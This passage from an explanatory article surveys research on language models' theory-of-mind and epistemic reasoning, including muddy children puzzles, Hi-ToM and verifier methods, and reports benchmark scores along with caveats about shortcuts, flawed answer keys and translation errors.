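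In one generated problem, two people are in a room with a mirror. There is one announcement that someone's forehead is muddy, followed by two that not everyone's is. The question is whether Robert can now know if everyone's forehead is muddy. There are four possible worlds at the start. The first announcement deletes the one with two clean foreheads, the second deletes the one with two muddy foreheads, and the third deletes nothing. The answer is yes, because "everyone's forehead is muddy" is false in both remaining worlds, so Robert knows that it is false.

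GPT-4 answered no. It explained that Robert couldn't tell whether his own forehead was muddy, which is a different question, and it overlooked the mirror. In May 2023 it solved 14 of 20 such problems (70%), while two researchers averaged 94% on a larger sample. GPT-4's score is now out of date, but the method is still useful.

Even if the answer key is correct, a program can get the right answers without the intended reasoning. Sileo and Lernould trained a small text classifier on 11,200 of their problems to look for shortcuts, and it scored 83% on problems it hadn't seen. They assumed that the problems it answered correctly and confidently contained cues in the wording. They also point out that SMCDEL itself would get a perfect score, though people might be reluctant to say that it has a theory of mind. Their problems don't test false beliefs, because they use S5 knowledge and truthful public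 announcements.

### Familiar puzzles and unfamiliar ones

The muddy children puzzle appears in many textbooks, so a language model may recognise it and apply a known solution. If k children are muddy and the father says that at least q are, the muddy ones first know their own state in round k − q + 1. Anyone who knows this formula can solve the puzzle without reasoning about possible worlds.

*Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) varies the story and the logic separately. It uses three classic stories and four new ones, including one about gymnasts waiting to hear who has reached a final. In the standard version of each puzzle, everyone sees everyone else. In the other version, each person sees a random selection of people, so the formula for the standard version no longer works. A program finds its answers by deleting worlds round by round.

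The test had 1,400 puzzles, each with ten people. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know" in the first round in which the person in question could work out her own state, so "I don't know" was always wrong. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of "yes" and "no" cases a model finds with the share of its "yes" and "no" answers that are right. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Classic story, standard view | New story, standard view | Classic story, random view | New story, random view |
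|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Changing the story made little difference in the standard version, so these models weren't just repeating memorised answers, but changing who sees whom had a large effect. The number of worlds can't explain this effect, because the random-view puzzles are smaller. They all begin with the announcement that at least eight of the ten people have the property in question, which leaves 56 worlds, whereas a standard puzzle that begins with "at least one" has 1,023.

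This pattern fits models that apply the formula, but it doesn't prove that they do. The random puzzles all require a model to track ten different views and reason through three rounds, whereas some of the standard puzzles need only one round. Even a system that reasoned from the possible worlds might therefore make more mistakes on the random puzzles.

Gabay and colleagues also tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, that scored only 46 to 52% on the standard muddy children puzzle, and left them out of the main comparison. The researchers instructed the models to write the answer before the explanation, so a model that does no reasoning before it starts to write couldn't work through the rounds before answering. This may explain some of the low scores.

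### Following a belief through the story

Step-by-step answers contain more information than a final "yes" or "no", and dynamic epistemic logic can provide the correct belief at every step. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *DEL-ToM*, used this to improve small language models without retraining them. The model reads a story one sentence at a time and records how each sentence affects the belief in question. For example, the question might be where Owen thinks Liam thinks Chloe thinks the celery is. Chloe puts it in a green bucket while all three are in the room, so the entry becomes "green bucket". After she leaves, Liam moves it to a red bathtub, but the entry stays the same because Chloe missed the move and the others know she did.

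To train a verifier for these answers, Wu and colleagues generated 20,000 problems and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step answer to each. They labelled each step right or wrong using a simulator, which applied the product update to find the correct belief after each sentence. They then trained a language model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to estimate how likely a step is to be right.

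For each test question, a small model writes up to 1,024 answers. The verifier scores every step, and a program combines the step scores into one score per answer, for instance by taking the lowest. The program then adds up the scores of answers that reach the same conclusion and picks the conclusion with the highest total. Suppose three answers that end in "bucket" score 0.2 each and one that ends in "bathtub" scores 0.9. The program picks the bathtub because its total is 0.9 against 0.6, although a majority vote would pick the bucket.

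The next table shows the percentage of correct answers on Hi-ToM, a set of generated stories about moved objects with questions up to fourth order. The first number in each cell is the score for a single answer, and the second is the score with the verifier.

| Order | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.2-3B | Llama3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.8 → 85.0 | 59.7 → 65.0 | 52.0 → 72.5 | 52.0 → 80.0 | 40.0 → 53.8 |
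| 2 | 79.3 → 90.0 | 45.2 → 55.0 | 35.0 → 47.5 | 43.2 → 82.5 | 28.5 → 61.5 |
| 3 | 70.2 → 82.5 | 47.0 → 62.5 | 31.5 → 52.5 | 37.0 → 82.5 | 41.5 → 84.6 |
| 4 | 46.0 → 65.0 | 47.8 → 57.5 | 34.0 → 47.5 | 36.8 → 75.0 | 29.2 → 58.3 |

Majority voting over many answers did not help, so the gains come from the verifier and not just from extra attempts. But the verifier is at least twice as large as any model in the table and was trained on stories from the same generator as the test, so some of the skill is the verifier's. On a separate set of hand-written stories, Qwen3-4B improved from 84.4% to 89.4%, while the smallest model fell from 14.5% to 12.5% on the false-belief stories.

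In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a method called RecToM, which builds one person's view inside another's. To find out what Elizabeth thinks Isabella thinks, it first keeps only the events that Elizabeth observes and assumes that her beliefs stay the same between them. It then does the same for Isabella, starting from Elizabeth's version of the story instead of the true one. The answer is whatever holds at the end of the resulting version. The language model interprets the sentences and infers who can observe what, and ordinary code carries out most of the updates.

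On 400 Hi-ToM questions, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 scored between 76% and 92% with a standard step-by-step prompt, and between 98.5% and 100% with RecToM. To test which parts of the method mattered, Lei and colleagues had the language model rather than the code do the updates, which lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. Keeping a list of observed events but no record of the resulting facts lowered accuracy by 4 to 11 points.

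Lei and colleagues also prove that the beliefs in RecToM obey KD45. However, each version of the story has exactly one state at each moment, and anything not listed in that state counts as false, so everybody believes each fact to be either true or false. This setup suits questions about where someone thinks an object is, but it can't represent Blair, who doesn't know how the coin landed.

### How deep the questions really go

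A high score on fourth-order questions is little evidence of fourth-order reasoning if the questions can be answered without it. Suppose Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch somebody move a cake, and all see one another watching. The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" has four levels of belief, but a language model can answer it correctly just by giving the cake's new location.

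*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts how many different events settle the successive parts of a question: what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on. Only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM depend on four different events, and 26 depend on one. In 85% of them, the correct answer is also the object's real location or the answer to a shorter version of the question.

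They also found problems with the answer key. Hi-ToM contains every question in two prompt formats, and for 138 of its 600 questions the two copies have different official answers. When You and colleagues ran RecToM on Hi-ToM themselves, Gemini 3 Flash scored 67.5%, compared with 98.5% in the original study. The conflicting answers may partly explain the gap, but the two studies also differed in question selection and prompt setup.

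You and colleagues then wrote their own stories, in which every level of a question depends on a different event. They tested four models in September 2026, with no answer options and without extended thinking, a setting in which a model reasons at length before it answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Order | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
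|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0 | 69.5 | 72.5 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 62.0 | 33.0 | 34.5 | 49.0 |
| 3 | 58.5 | 42.5 | 41.0 | 32.5 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 16.0 | 17.0 | 14.5 |
| 5 | 36.0 | 21.5 | 16.0 | 14.0 |

These numbers understate what the models can do, since their average rose to 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth with extended thinking. Scores also depend heavily on the answer format. With seven options to choose from, Claude Opus 5.5 went from 34.0% to 92.4% on the prose versions of the stories, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 36.2% to 30.0%. The 1,000 questions behind the table come from only ten basic plots, varied by name, setting and wording, so one awkward plot can affect many questions.

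Twenty people answered questions about three of the stories and got 7% of the fourth-order questions right. But they couldn't reread the stories, and they got only 58% of the first-order questions right. Much of their difficulty was probably in remembering the stories, so their scores aren't a fair standard for models that have the text available when they answer.

### Errors in translation

Some systems use a language model only to translate the story and leave the reasoning to a program, so researchers can distinguish translation errors from reasoning errors. In *ToM-LM*, Tang and Belle (2024) had GPT-3.5 translate 200 MindGames problems into SMCDEL's input language. For a problem about four people who each draw a card, the translation has to list four facts, such as "Conrad picked a red card", specify who sees which card, and express the announcements and the question in symbols.

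| What GPT-3.5 did | Usable output | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 99.5% | 58% |
| Translated, and SMCDEL answered | 78% | 49% |
| Answered directly, after training on 150 examples | 100% | 76% |
| Translated after training on 150 examples, and SMCDEL answered | 94.5% | 91% |

Adding an exact checker made the results worse when the language model had no extra training. Of its 200 translations, 44 didn't run and 58 ran but gave the wrong answer. In those 58 cases, SMCDEL evaluated its input correctly, but the translation didn't match the problem in the text. After training, 11 translations failed to run and 7 gave a wrong answer. These figures may miss some errors, because a faulty translation of a yes-or-no problem can still give the right answer by luck.

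You et al. found the same weakness in newer models. In their method, a language model turns the story into a list of records of who observed each event and who was aware of their observing it, and a fixed program looks up the answers. On 90 questions, accuracy was 73.1% with records written by language models and 100% with correct records, so all the errors came from turning the stories into records. Lei et al. describe similar mistakes. In a set of dialogues, a character joins a conversation late and hears only the end, but the language model treats her as having heard everything.

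Translation in this sense, however, requires much of the reasoning that the question is supposed to test, as it did when Bolander drew Sally's arrow by hand. For example, a record that says Ben secretly watched Amy already contains the fact that Amy doesn't know he was watching. The perfect score with correct records shows that looking up the answer is easy once somebody has worked out who was aware of what.

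### What a right answer shows

Dissing and Bolander built an epistemic model into their robot, and anyone can inspect the model's worlds and arrows. A language model's correct answer is not evidence that it contains a similar model, since a familiar formula, a cue in the wording or a single shared event may be enough to produce the same answer.

You and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in two models whose inner workings researchers can inspect, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. They hid one paragraph of the story at a time from the part of the computation that produces the answer. When the model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the deciding event made its answer more than 100,000 times less likely. Hiding the paragraphs that settle the earlier parts of the question had little effect. This suggests that the models answer directly from the deciding event without working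 through each person's view in turn, but the experiments don't rule out nested representations.

On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a shorter version of the question. These errors resemble those in Cheryl's Birthday, where many people seem to have shortened a nested statement before using it. Similar answers don't show that people and language models arrive at them in the same way.

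Another approach tests whether a model acts sensibly on what others know. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, had two copies of a model play a game in which each has a profession and both must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Two of the words each fit one player's profession, a third loosely fits both, and the fourth is a common word unrelated to either. If only the first player knows the other's profession, both should choose the second player's word, since the second player can't know which word fits the first. If neither knows the other's profession, Rocca and colleagues expect both to choose the unrelated word.

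Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. When neither did, it struggled unless prompted to consider what the other player knew. Most of the other 13 models, nearly all of them much smaller, made the expected choice in only 20 to 30% of games when one player knew more than the other. Their written reasoning often treated private knowledge as shared. The evidence about reasoning is less reliable than the scores, because Gemini 3.1 Pro also classified the errors. The expected choice is also debatable when neither player knows the other's profession, since two players who both choose some other word coordinate just as well if their words match.
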